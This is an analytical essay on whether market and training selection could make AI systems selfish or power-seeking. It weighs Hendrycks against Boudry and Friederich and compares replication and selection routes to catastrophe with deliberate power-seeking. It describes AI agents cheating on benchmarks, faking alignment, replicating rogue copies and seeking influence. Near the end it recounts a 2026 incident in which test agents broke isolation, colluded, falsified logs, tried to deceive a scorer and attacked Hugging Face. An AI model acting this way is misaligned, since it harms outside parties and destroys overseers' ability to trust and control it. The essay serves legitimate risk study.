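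The simulated market supports Cowen's argument, because its fines worked even though the agents had no information about them. A contract can therefore work through selection, even on agents with no interest in pay. But a principal can fine agents only for errors that somebody detects.

AIs that please people may still harm them. Hendrycks distinguishes between being useful and appearing useful, and points out that people who try to reward an AI for true answers actually reward answers they believe. He adds that people already spread things that harm them, such as social media posts that encourage eating disorders. Harris has since built part of the model Cowen asked for. In it, people do the selecting and deceiving them can still be an advantage, but the model doesn't include contracts, which Cowen also wanted.

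Boudry and Friederich point to two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that cheap reactors would drive out safe ones. Regulation helped in both industries.

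Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from nuclear reactors in two ways. Engineers know the specific ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, whereas nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose AI. Engineers also understand how a reactor works far better than anyone understands a deep-learning system. Boudry and Friederich think neither difference would favour selfishness in particular.

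A third difference seems more damaging to the comparison, because an airline's customers are on the plane and choose airlines accordingly, whereas an AI company's customers may suffer nothing if its agents deceive other people. Hendrycks himself compares selection among AIs to markets in which successful companies pollute, and a factory's customers may likewise live far from its smoke. Aviation's record is grounds for optimism about harms that buyers notice and care about, or that regulators punish.

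### Whether the selection is natural

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. To separate them, they borrow an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 described evolving populations as points in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that can make evolution more or less like the textbook case, and Lewontin's conditions are only the minimum. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not mutate. The table compares the textbook case with AI development as Boudry and Friederich see it.

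| Feature | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Accurate, but the main source of new variants is unclear |
| Size of changes | Mostly small steps | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and from older systems |
| Source of variants | Undirected mutation | Often engineers who partly foresee the effects |
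| Selection | Nobody chooses | People choose |

Some of these differences are less reassuring than they seem. Inheritance between rival AI systems mixes their lineages, but it can also spread a harmful trait faster, as when one species of bacteria passes antibiotic resistance to another. A large redesign can carry a fault along with an improvement.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described three kinds of selection. In methodical selection, a breeder pursues a trait on purpose. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. In natural selection, nobody chooses. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", while nature selects for the good of the organism.

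Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case. People have bred many kinds for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is often killed or kept from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of a ruthless competitor. But Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Fighting dogs became aggressive because their breeders wanted aggression, and an army could breed lethal AIs in the same way.

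In an appendix, Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions are met, but argue that it greatly affects what kind of creature results. Hendrycks's evidence that selection breeds selfishness comes from parasites and lions, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them would reproduce, while his evidence that selection will act on AIs comes from companies and customers choosing products. The objection succeeds on this point, because a tendency of blind selection need not carry over to a population in which people decide what to copy.

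However, people who control copying do not always get what they want, as the example of the arithmetic firm showed. Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication requires only that people control reproduction, not that they know which traits their choices favour.

Boudry and Friederich also suspect that natural selection is losing its importance on Earth. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals, and people increasingly direct the evolution of the species they farm. Boudry and Friederich expect a superintelligent AI to plan its own changes, because it would have no reason to submit to a blind, clumsy process. That might be true of a single AI without rivals, but if there were many, each could plan brilliantly and still lose to another, as companies with clever managers do. In Harris's model, programs design their own successors, and selection among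 lineages still continues.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AIs reproduce without supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. They would expect the survivors to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles of jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich think somebody might set up such a contest deliberately, or let AIs loose by mistake.

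Human involvement does not determine which of the two settings applies, as Domingos's robots show. People built the wall and chose the contest, but which robots reproduce depends on which survive inside it. Selection would work similarly if an AI company let its agents compete for customers and automatically copied the most profitable ones, with customers' approval in place of combat.

### What counts as selfish

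Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it increases one's own propagation, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require malice. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and by one estimate such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise the chicks as their own. Hendrycks also counts many cases in which an AI takes over a person's job as selfish behavior, whether or not the AI wants anything.

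That last example shows how broad the definition is. A translation program that is cheaper and better than a human translator spreads at the translator's expense, but its users benefit and nobody would call it a catastrophe. So knowing that selection favors AIs that are selfish in this sense is not enough to tell us how much harm they would do.

Boudry and Friederich find the word "selfish" misleading for domesticated populations. Breeders' taste explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, without any need to say that the dog's genes manipulate breeders. They would call an AI selfish if its own survival were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. Such an AI would need situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people trained it. Boudry and Friederich are right that nobody has shown that a competitive market would produce this kind of AI.

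Much of Hendrycks's argument holds even if selection does not make AIs selfish. The agents that skipped their working had no goal of surviving, yet they spread while their customers got worse answers. An AI can do harm if the features that get it copied also hurt people, whether or not we call those features selfish. Harmful AIs with no goal of surviving might still be easier to deal with than AIs that want to survive, because they would not resist a change in the payment rules.

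The two meanings of selfishness lead to different conclusions about deception. An AI that understood its breeders' standards might pretend to be docile and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Their objection applies to deliberate deception, but a moth whose wings resemble a predator's eyes deceives birds without hiding any aims. Similarly, if a developer keeps the models that make the best impression, a habit of covering up errors can spread.

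Boudry and Friederich add that selfishness would take many generations to build up through Darwinian selection, and that designers would have to miss or tolerate it in every one. They know of no good reason to expect this. Their objection is fair, but a slow build-up is hardest to see at the start. In the invented firm, the corner-cutters had a 10% advantage but still made up only 9% of the population after 24 rounds.

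### Altruism between AIs and people

A simple model shows why selection tends to reduce altruism. Suppose each altruist in a population gives up $c$ to provide a benefit $b$ to another member chosen at random. If a share $p$ of the population is altruistic, everyone receives $pb$ on average, but altruists are left with only $pb-c$. Altruists always end up with $c$ less than the others, so their share shrinks. This happens even if $b$ is greater than $c$, when everyone would be better off in a population of only altruists than in one with none.

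Altruism survives in nature because organisms are selective about whom they help. Hendrycks examines several mechanisms that determine who gets help and expects that none of them would lead AIs to help people.

Reciprocity means helping others in the expectation of help in return. If two parties have a chance $w$ of meeting again, and each stops helping once the other stops, a helper gains overall when $wb>c$, where $b$ is the benefit of being helped and $c$ is the loss from helping. If $b$ is three times $c$, the chance of meeting again must exceed one in three. Hendrycks expects the benefit that people can offer to shrink as AIs overtake them. If it falls below $c$, an AI loses by helping people even if another meeting is certain. He compares this to people's relations with ravens, which have little to offer us.

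Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, it favours help when $rb>c$, where $r$ is relatedness, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks misstates the rule by requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, but the correct version supports his argument. Relatedness is one between identical copies of an AI and about zero between an AI and a person. The copies would therefore evolve to help each other whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, but kin selection would not favour helping people.

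Selection between groups also favours cooperation, but only within the group. Chimpanzees, for example, are often kind to their own troop and vicious to other troops. Hendrycks thinks AI-only groups would eventually outcompete mixed groups of AIs and people.

Hendrycks argues that it would be foolish to assume people will be safe because more intelligent AIs might also be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximize pleasure, for example, might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. Hendrycks does not claim to know that any of the three assumptions is false.

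These arguments are persuasive for AIs that nobody breeds. In a breeder setting, where people choose which AIs to copy, AIs can evolve to be helpful without being related to people. Guide dogs aren't related to their owners, but their breeds flourish because people breed dogs that help. If helping people means an AI makes $c$ fewer copies of itself, but people who like the help make $k$ more copies of it, helpfulness spreads when $k>c$. Reciprocity works in the same way, because people's control over copying is valuable even to an AI that can do everything else better than they can.

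The claim about altruism therefore does not independently support Hendrycks's conclusion, because the failure of kinship and reciprocity matters much less if people keep control of copying. He expects them to lose that control by handing more and more decisions to AIs in order to compete. His conclusion also concerns the most influential AIs, which may not be the most numerous. A company might choose a cheap agent for its advertisements but test the one that runs a power station far more strictly.

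### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In an article published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on April 20, 2026, Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder from ecosystem settings. They suggest that AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution, a change in what kinds of thing evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Hendrycks claims that AIs are already evolving freely, whereas Müller and colleagues claim only that research is bringing this closer.

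According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect whether people can control their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. But developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species largely because humans are cleverer. Selecting for intelligence could therefore weaken the control that breeding depends on, even if nobody selects for disobedience.

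In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that a desire for dominance does not automatically come with intelligence. He gives the example of chess computers, which people have selected for ability for decades. They play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He concludes that somebody has to program a desire for dominance, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

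The chess example refutes the idea that any increase in ability weakens control. It is less useful against Müller and colleagues, because skill at chess doesn't help an AI escape, just as producing milk doesn't help a cow escape. The skills that developers now want, such as writing code and persuading people, are also the ones an AI would need to get around a safeguard. Lande and Arnold studied this kind of correlation between traits, but researchers would have to measure it in AI systems. It could be weak, or developers could outweigh it by selecting strongly enough for obedience.

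Boudry and Müller's team also disagree about where breeding ends. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its agents are chosen to produce offspring based on their scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming tasks that people chose. He is right to call this breeding, but one of those agents got a perfect score by cheating, and people have less control than the word suggests if agents can manipulate their scores. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds.

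Selection also continues after a developer has finished a model. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, note that a company may select for docility while the platforms that use its models select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry counts this as breeding too, and argues that having many breeders with different preferences makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish and dominant, just as dog breeders have produced many different kinds of dog.

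This is a good reason to doubt that one type of AI will take over everywhere. But different breeders can still apply some of the same selection pressures. Nearly all of them prefer an AI that is cheap to run, and few will abandon one their business depends on. If the AIs favoured by these shared pressures also tend to be more harmful, variety in other respects gives little protection.

Boudry published his objections at length online, including in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 19, 2026), and then condensed them into a letter to the journal. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls Müller and colleagues' view of how near it is "overstated". He argues that AI has always been under human control. For deception to evolve, he says, deceptive agents would have to beat honest ones over many generations, but companies that find deceptive behavior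 train their next models to avoid it. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition has also rewarded companies for better alignment, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

Better test scores are some evidence that companies are selecting for obedience, but they could also mean that models have become better at passing the tests. Even 32-byte programs in an artificial-life experiment evolved to behave differently when tested. A developer would need evidence from outside the tests to distinguish between these explanations.

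Müller and colleagues replied on July 2. They begin with the precautionary principle, as stated in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Since the possible outcomes of AI include the collapse of human society, they argue that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They think it should be alarming that they and Hendrycks share the same intuition.

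This appeal to caution gives a reason to act without knowing how near the danger is, but it does not show that Boudry misjudged how near it is. It also goes beyond the Rio Declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures, because it considers only the worst outcome and ignores costs. The agreement between experts is also limited evidence, because Müller and colleagues build on Hendrycks's work and did not reach their view independently.

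In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle tends to ignore the harm done by refusing a technology. In his view, opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. He also cites countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he accepts that a special rule for catastrophes might be reasonable. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the disagreement over caution matters mainly for broader and more expensive controls.

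Müller and colleagues answer that even a careful breeder has to judge a complex AI by its behavior, as farmers judged animals without knowing their genes, and that testing behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an AI fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A company that tested it on 100,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then gave it ten million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day. Selecting AIs by their test results cannot remove a fault that never appears in the tests, and it may spread the fault if the same design also scores well.

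Boudry responds, correctly, that breeders have always worked this way, but *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions that some varieties of potato turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A bad potato harms the people who eat it, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model would be present in every copy at once. The weakness of Müller and colleagues' argument is that it applies to any software that nobody fully understands, whether or not the software evolved. The argument shows that breeding can go badly wrong, but it doesn't show that AIs are about to escape their breeders.

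Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that can deceive people gains leverage over them, whether that ability evolved or came from training. The AI could use this leverage to acquire other abilities, including self-replication with inherited variation, which would make an ecosystem setting possible. This answers Boudry's demand for evidence of evolved deception, because the first AIs to deceive people would not need to have evolved the ability. But the argument includes no estimate of how likely any AI is to take this route.

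Boudry denies that current models deceive in the way evolved organisms do. He says a language model trained on human writing will produce lies where a human character would lie, just as it will produce declarations of love in a romance. The future of a gene for deceptive wing markings depends on whether the markings fool birds, but according to Boudry, nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone.

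That last claim is too strong. He himself explains that an agent's test score largely decides whether it has offspring in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so faking the score can affect whether the agent has offspring. The prompts in the simulated market depended on their earnings in the same way. His claim fits a chatbot whose developer ignores its conversations when building the next version, but it fits less well the more the developer relies on users' reactions.

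Boudry also says that AI systems want nothing and would wait forever if nobody asked them for anything. A reader commenting on his essay cited an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. People had started those agents, and nothing suggests that the agents had evolved a drive to survive. But an AI that starts work only when asked can still be dangerous if it can then go far beyond the request.

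Müller and colleagues cite the self-replication experiments to show that the threat is close. The experiments are good evidence that one requirement for an ecosystem setting is nearly met, but not that selection would then change the copies.

The exchange ends with a dispute over an analogy that Müller and colleagues drew in April, when they asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant people knew the possible routes for new animal diseases before 2020 and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. The reply is about regulation and doesn't answer his objection about timing.

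A better answer is that viruses needed their long history because they could gain the ability to invade cells only through blind selection. AI systems learn to write code and break into computers during training, so an escaped AI would start with the kind of skills that viruses took ages to evolve. It would also start with the docility its developers had trained into it. Another reader of Boudry's points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and seldom bite. How long the docility lasted would depend on how much it reduced copying. If ruthless variants began as 1% of the escaped population and had the same advantage as the corner-cutters in the invented firm, they would make up half of it after about 48 rounds, or two days at one round an hour.

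## Routes to catastrophe, compared with deliberate power-seeking

Escaped AIs could turn ruthless within two days and still do little harm if they were few or easy to remove. Replication and selection might lead to a catastrophe by several routes, none of which requires an AI that deliberately seeks power. A self-copying population could take over or disable machines that people need. Competition could push people to hand so many decisions to AIs that they lose their own influence. Humans and AIs could also combine into a larger unit in which the humans are dependent parts.

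### A population that people cannot remove

This route begins with copies of an AI running on machines where their developer cannot switch them off. They multiply faster than people remove them, and each incomplete clean-up leaves behind the copies that are hardest to find. The population grows until it crowds out other uses of computing power or crashes the machines that run hospitals, payments or power grids. The damage lasts long enough that people run short of what they need to live.

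Researchers have demonstrated parts of the early steps in laboratories. The weakest step is growth from a persistent nuisance into a population large enough to damage a whole society. Even two million hijacked household devices would have very little computing power for AI. Data centers have far more, but copies there would depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply and could cut off.

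A parasite also gains nothing by killing its host if it dies too. Suppose that a copy uses a share $h$ of its machine's computing power. With more power it makes new copies faster, but the owner is also more likely to notice and remove it. A simple version of this trade-off is

$$R=\frac{\sqrt h}{a+ch}$$

R is the number of copies made per day divided by the rate of removal per day. The removal rate has a constant part, $a$, and a part that grows at rate $c$ with $h$, the share of the machine a copy uses. R is highest when $h=a/c$. If $a$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.5, the best share is 4%, which gives an R of 5. A copy that uses the whole machine has an R of only 1.9.

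The modest copies eventually outcompete the greedy ones because they can maintain their numbers with only 20% of machines free, while the greedy copies need 52%. But when many machines are free, the greedy copies multiply faster, adding 0.48 copies a day per existing copy, compared with 0.16 for the modest copies. Selection might therefore make a long-lasting infestation milder without preventing severe damage in the first wave.

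This restraint also depends on people removing copies. If owners could seldom remove even those that used the most resources, so that $c$ fell to 0.02, the best share would be the whole machine. Selection works only against damage that reduces copying. Rabies kills nearly every animal that falls ill with it, but usually after the animal has had a chance to bite another. The Morris worm crashed machines by mistake, which did not help it spread.

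Defenders can also use AIs to find unwanted copies and repair the flaws that let them in. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, calls such defenses "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the defender understands more than the intruder. If AIs become more sophisticated than people, the defense must also be an AI, subject to the same pressures. For example, a company that kept whichever detectors raised the fewest alarms could end up with detectors that missed most intruders.

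### Companies that hand decisions to AIs

People could also lose control without any AI escaping. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that tend towards the same result no matter which people or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

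In Critch's main story, software companies sell programs that can do a manager's job. Businesses that use them work faster, and the others fall behind. The automated businesses trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the businesses are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the businesses too much to stop them. The businesses go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

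Critch also tells two other versions of the story, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do and one in which banks automate themselves instead of falling out of use. All three end the same way because competition to produce more drives them. Preventing one company from automating would not change the ending, since another would take its place.

Selection here acts on ways of running a business. A method spreads because the companies that use it grow and their rivals copy it, even if nobody wants the eventual result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to several systems through which people influence society, which earlier work had studied separately. They argue that people could lose this influence without hostile AIs or any single transformative advance in AI.

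*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which companies use AI widely and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. It classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents contributing and no single event defining it.

Christiano describes how the same thing could happen inside institutions. AI would make trial and error far more powerful, and trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and a company can raise its profits by serving its customers or by manipulating them. People would notice many of these failures and correct the measurements, but Christiano thinks the system would eventually become too complicated for them to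 correct. They might never all agree, at any one time, that things had gone wrong.

The weakest step in Critch's scenario is the one from automated companies to companies that no longer serve anybody. The companies still have shareholders, who need food and water. Competition may force a company to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. An AI manager that did what its shareholders wanted would warn them long before the drinking water ran out.

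Looking after people may also cost a company very little. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends 5% of its profits on people's needs and grows by 19%. After fifty years, the second company has grown about 6,000-fold, and the first is only about 1.5 times as large as the second.

There is more reason to worry if human oversight slows a company down. A company that grew by only 10% a year because its AIs had to wait for human approval would be less than a seventy-fifth the size of its automated rival after fifty years. A board might therefore give up its regular checks even though it still wanted the company to benefit people. Every board might prefer that all companies kept the checks, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. Laws or agreements between companies could solve this problem, so Critch's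 story also assumes that people fail to make them in time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a shortage of chips could slow that progress, and people might use the delay to recover some control. They might equally find that they could no longer manage without the systems they already had.

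### People as dependent parts

Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They can now live and reproduce only as parts of larger cells. This was a major evolutionary transition, after which selection acted on the combined unit. Rainey considers whether humans and AI could go through a similar change, both in the 2023 article that reports the experiment with red and green bacteria and in later work with Michael Hochberg.

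People would first have to become unable to live without AIs. Particular people would then have to be copied together with particular AIs, so that combinations that worked well left more successors. Over many generations, people might lose abilities that their AIs supplied, as mitochondria lost most of the genes they once needed.

The joint copying is the hardest part to believe. In Rainey's experiment, researchers arranged it for the bacteria, but nobody arranges it for families and their AIs. Children do not inherit their parents' chatbots, and companies replace their models every year or two. The bacterial experiment took 35 rounds, and 35 human generations of thirty years each would take more than a thousand years.

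Copying by imitation would be faster, because a town or business could adopt another's successful arrangement of people and AIs without waiting for a new generation. But such copying is hard to distinguish from the competition between companies that Critch describes, so the idea of a major transition adds little to the forecast for the next few decades.

Dependence isn't necessarily catastrophic either. Most people already rely on farms and power stations that they could not rebuild. The danger is that selection acting on a whole system need not protect its parts. Selection among animals, for instance, favors bodies that destroy their own cells when those cells threaten the rest of the body.

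Even without a major transition, dependence on AI would make the other routes more dangerous. Hendrycks expects some AIs to become embedded in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, which would make them harder to switch off. A worm that disabled those AIs for a month could then cause a catastrophe, although it would be only a nuisance in a society that still had other ways to run its power stations.

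### The case for deliberate power-seeking

The better-known worry is that an AI would take power on purpose. It rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. The most prominent advocates of instrumental convergence are Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual examples of these intermediate goals, most of which are forms of power: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, gaining resources and information, becoming more intelligent, and keeping one's options open.

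*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In a toy example, an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes in random order, each is equally likely to come first. Staying on is therefore the better choice for three-quarters of the possible rankings, even if the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake.

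The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has developed the argument in more detail. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, can plan, and understand what power would allow them to do. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems but may find it hard to give them goals that never make them want power over humans. Some systems might then seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity. Each step of the argument could be wrong, and Carlsmith presents the conclusion as a risk rather than a certainty.

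*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges how Bostrom and Carlsmith use instrumental convergence. Bostrom claims that certain things would help agents with many different goals to succeed, and that such agents will therefore probably pursue them. The second claim doesn't follow automatically from the first. A stolen fortune would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they have other values and might get caught.

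This objection defeats any argument that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking. In the toy example, too, an agent whose goal included obeying its operators would let them switch it off. But training would have to produce such a goal, and developers cannot yet reliably check whether it has. How often capable AIs will seek power therefore depends on what training does to them, and cannot be worked out from the mathematics of random goals.

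### The two dangers compared

The table compares the two dangers in their simplest forms.

| | Unintended replication and selection | Deliberate power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a goal? | No. Features that lead to more copying are enough | Yes. The system has goals that power would serve |
| How capable must the system be? | A simple worm can do great damage. A system that replaces managers has to be good at the work | Capable enough to plan and to overcome human resistance |
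| How fast does the harm arrive? | Within hours for a worm, over years or decades for a loss of influence | Possibly all at once, after a long period of good behavior |
| Would testing one model reveal it? | Often not, because the harm also depends on the population and on what the environment rewards | Perhaps, unless the system recognizes the test and hides its intentions |
| What would stop it? | Removing copies faster, or changing which variants people and markets reward | Giving the system different goals, limiting its access, or detecting its plans in time |

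Testing one model can fail for different reasons in the two cases. A power-seeking model might already have the dangerous tendency when it is tested, and developers could in principle find it by examining the model's reasoning or internal workings. The model in the arithmetic market was not concealing anything. Its most careless prompts appeared only after several rounds of selection, and examining the first agent could not have shown what customers would pay for later.

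A remedy for one danger can also fail against the other. In the simulated market, fines worked on agents that knew nothing about them, but an agent that planned to gain power could take the fines into account and behave well until it no longer needed the money. A developer might also give every new model excellent goals, but customers could still keep selecting the prompts that made it cut corners.

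Hendrycks draws a similar contrast in an appendix, where he replaces instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence". On his account, different AIs come to have similar traits because those traits help them propagate, whether or not the AIs intend anything. His predictions differ from those of a theory of power-seeking. An agent that wanted power for itself would keep its resources, but Hendrycks points out that it might leave more successors by sharing resources with its offspring, making them slightly different so that no single weakness destroys them all, or sacrificing itself to save them.

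Hendrycks adds that extreme ambitions can reduce fitness. In a famous example of Bostrom's, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do badly among rivals without its senseless obsession. This objection is good if the rivals are about equally strong, but weaker if one AI is far ahead, because that AI faces little competition.

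His contrast is somewhat unfair to the other side, because he attributes to them the beliefs that any misalignment leads to doom and that only the leading laboratory's AI matters. Carlsmith's argument requires neither belief, since it allows for many systems and only some of them have to seek power.

### How one danger can lead to the other

Selection can produce systems that seek power deliberately. Christiano explains how this might happen during training, which tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways for a model to think, and keeps those that score well. Some may be "influence-seeking", meaning they tend to expand their own influence. If a model understands its situation well enough, an influence-seeking policy will score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence.

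Christiano does not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. A wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the goal that developers intend is a narrower target. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them. He considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible but less likely that it would arise almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

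Once deliberate power-seeking had arisen, selection could make it harder to remove. If developers gave more influence to the systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best strategy for gaining influence. Evaluators in Harris's model also reward deception without noticing it, but Christiano's systems would deceive deliberately.

The training he describes usually adjusts one model, so it resembles natural selection only loosely. He argues that the details make little difference, and that the same could happen if engineers used trial and error to design an automated company. In either case, the resulting system would seek power deliberately, even though no one had intended it to.

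Christiano expects such systems to be useful and look harmless at first. The danger comes when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, because the systems then have less reason to cooperate. He thinks such a failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A worm with no goals could therefore give goal-directed systems an opportunity to stop cooperating.

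Power-seeking can also lead to replication. A system that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to copy itself, and the copies could earn money or take over more machines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has described this kind of danger in its "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents operate outside human control, acquire resources and copy themselves. The agents could multiply in the same way whether the first one was stolen, escaped by accident or planned its escape.

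A power-seeking system that copied itself would face much the same problem as its developers: making sure the systems it created had the goals it intended. Suppose each round of copying altered the goals of 1% of the copies. After fifty rounds, about 40% of the copies would have different goals from the original, even if the changes had no effect on how fast the copies spread. If some changes sped up copying, the copies with those changes would become even more common. The system could avoid this by copying its weights exactly and preventing the copies from learning anything new, but the copies would then all share the same weaknesses.

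### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot.

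OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

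OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to generate correct flags without completing the tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of agents began working on ways to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in its flag.

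Some of the evidence suggests that the attack happened because a behavior spread from agent to agent, rather than because the agents were pursuing a goal. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting there, and after six hours, 76 were. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its assignment but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

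Methods also spread. Agents developed a way to falsify parts of their action records and posted it on the board, and at least 96 of the about 1,300 records the investigators studied contained falsified entries. After one agent disabled itself with an experiment, others posted warnings not to repeat it. One of the earliest agents on the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then assigned work to many others.

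The methods on the board therefore varied, passed from agent to agent and spread at different rates, so they roughly met Lewontin's conditions. But the agents read the methods and judged which were useful, so the process was more like breeding than blind selection. The agents themselves did not reproduce. Their numbers grew because OpenAI started new batches, and activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on July 12.

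There is stronger evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal. The investigators had an AI classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
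| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

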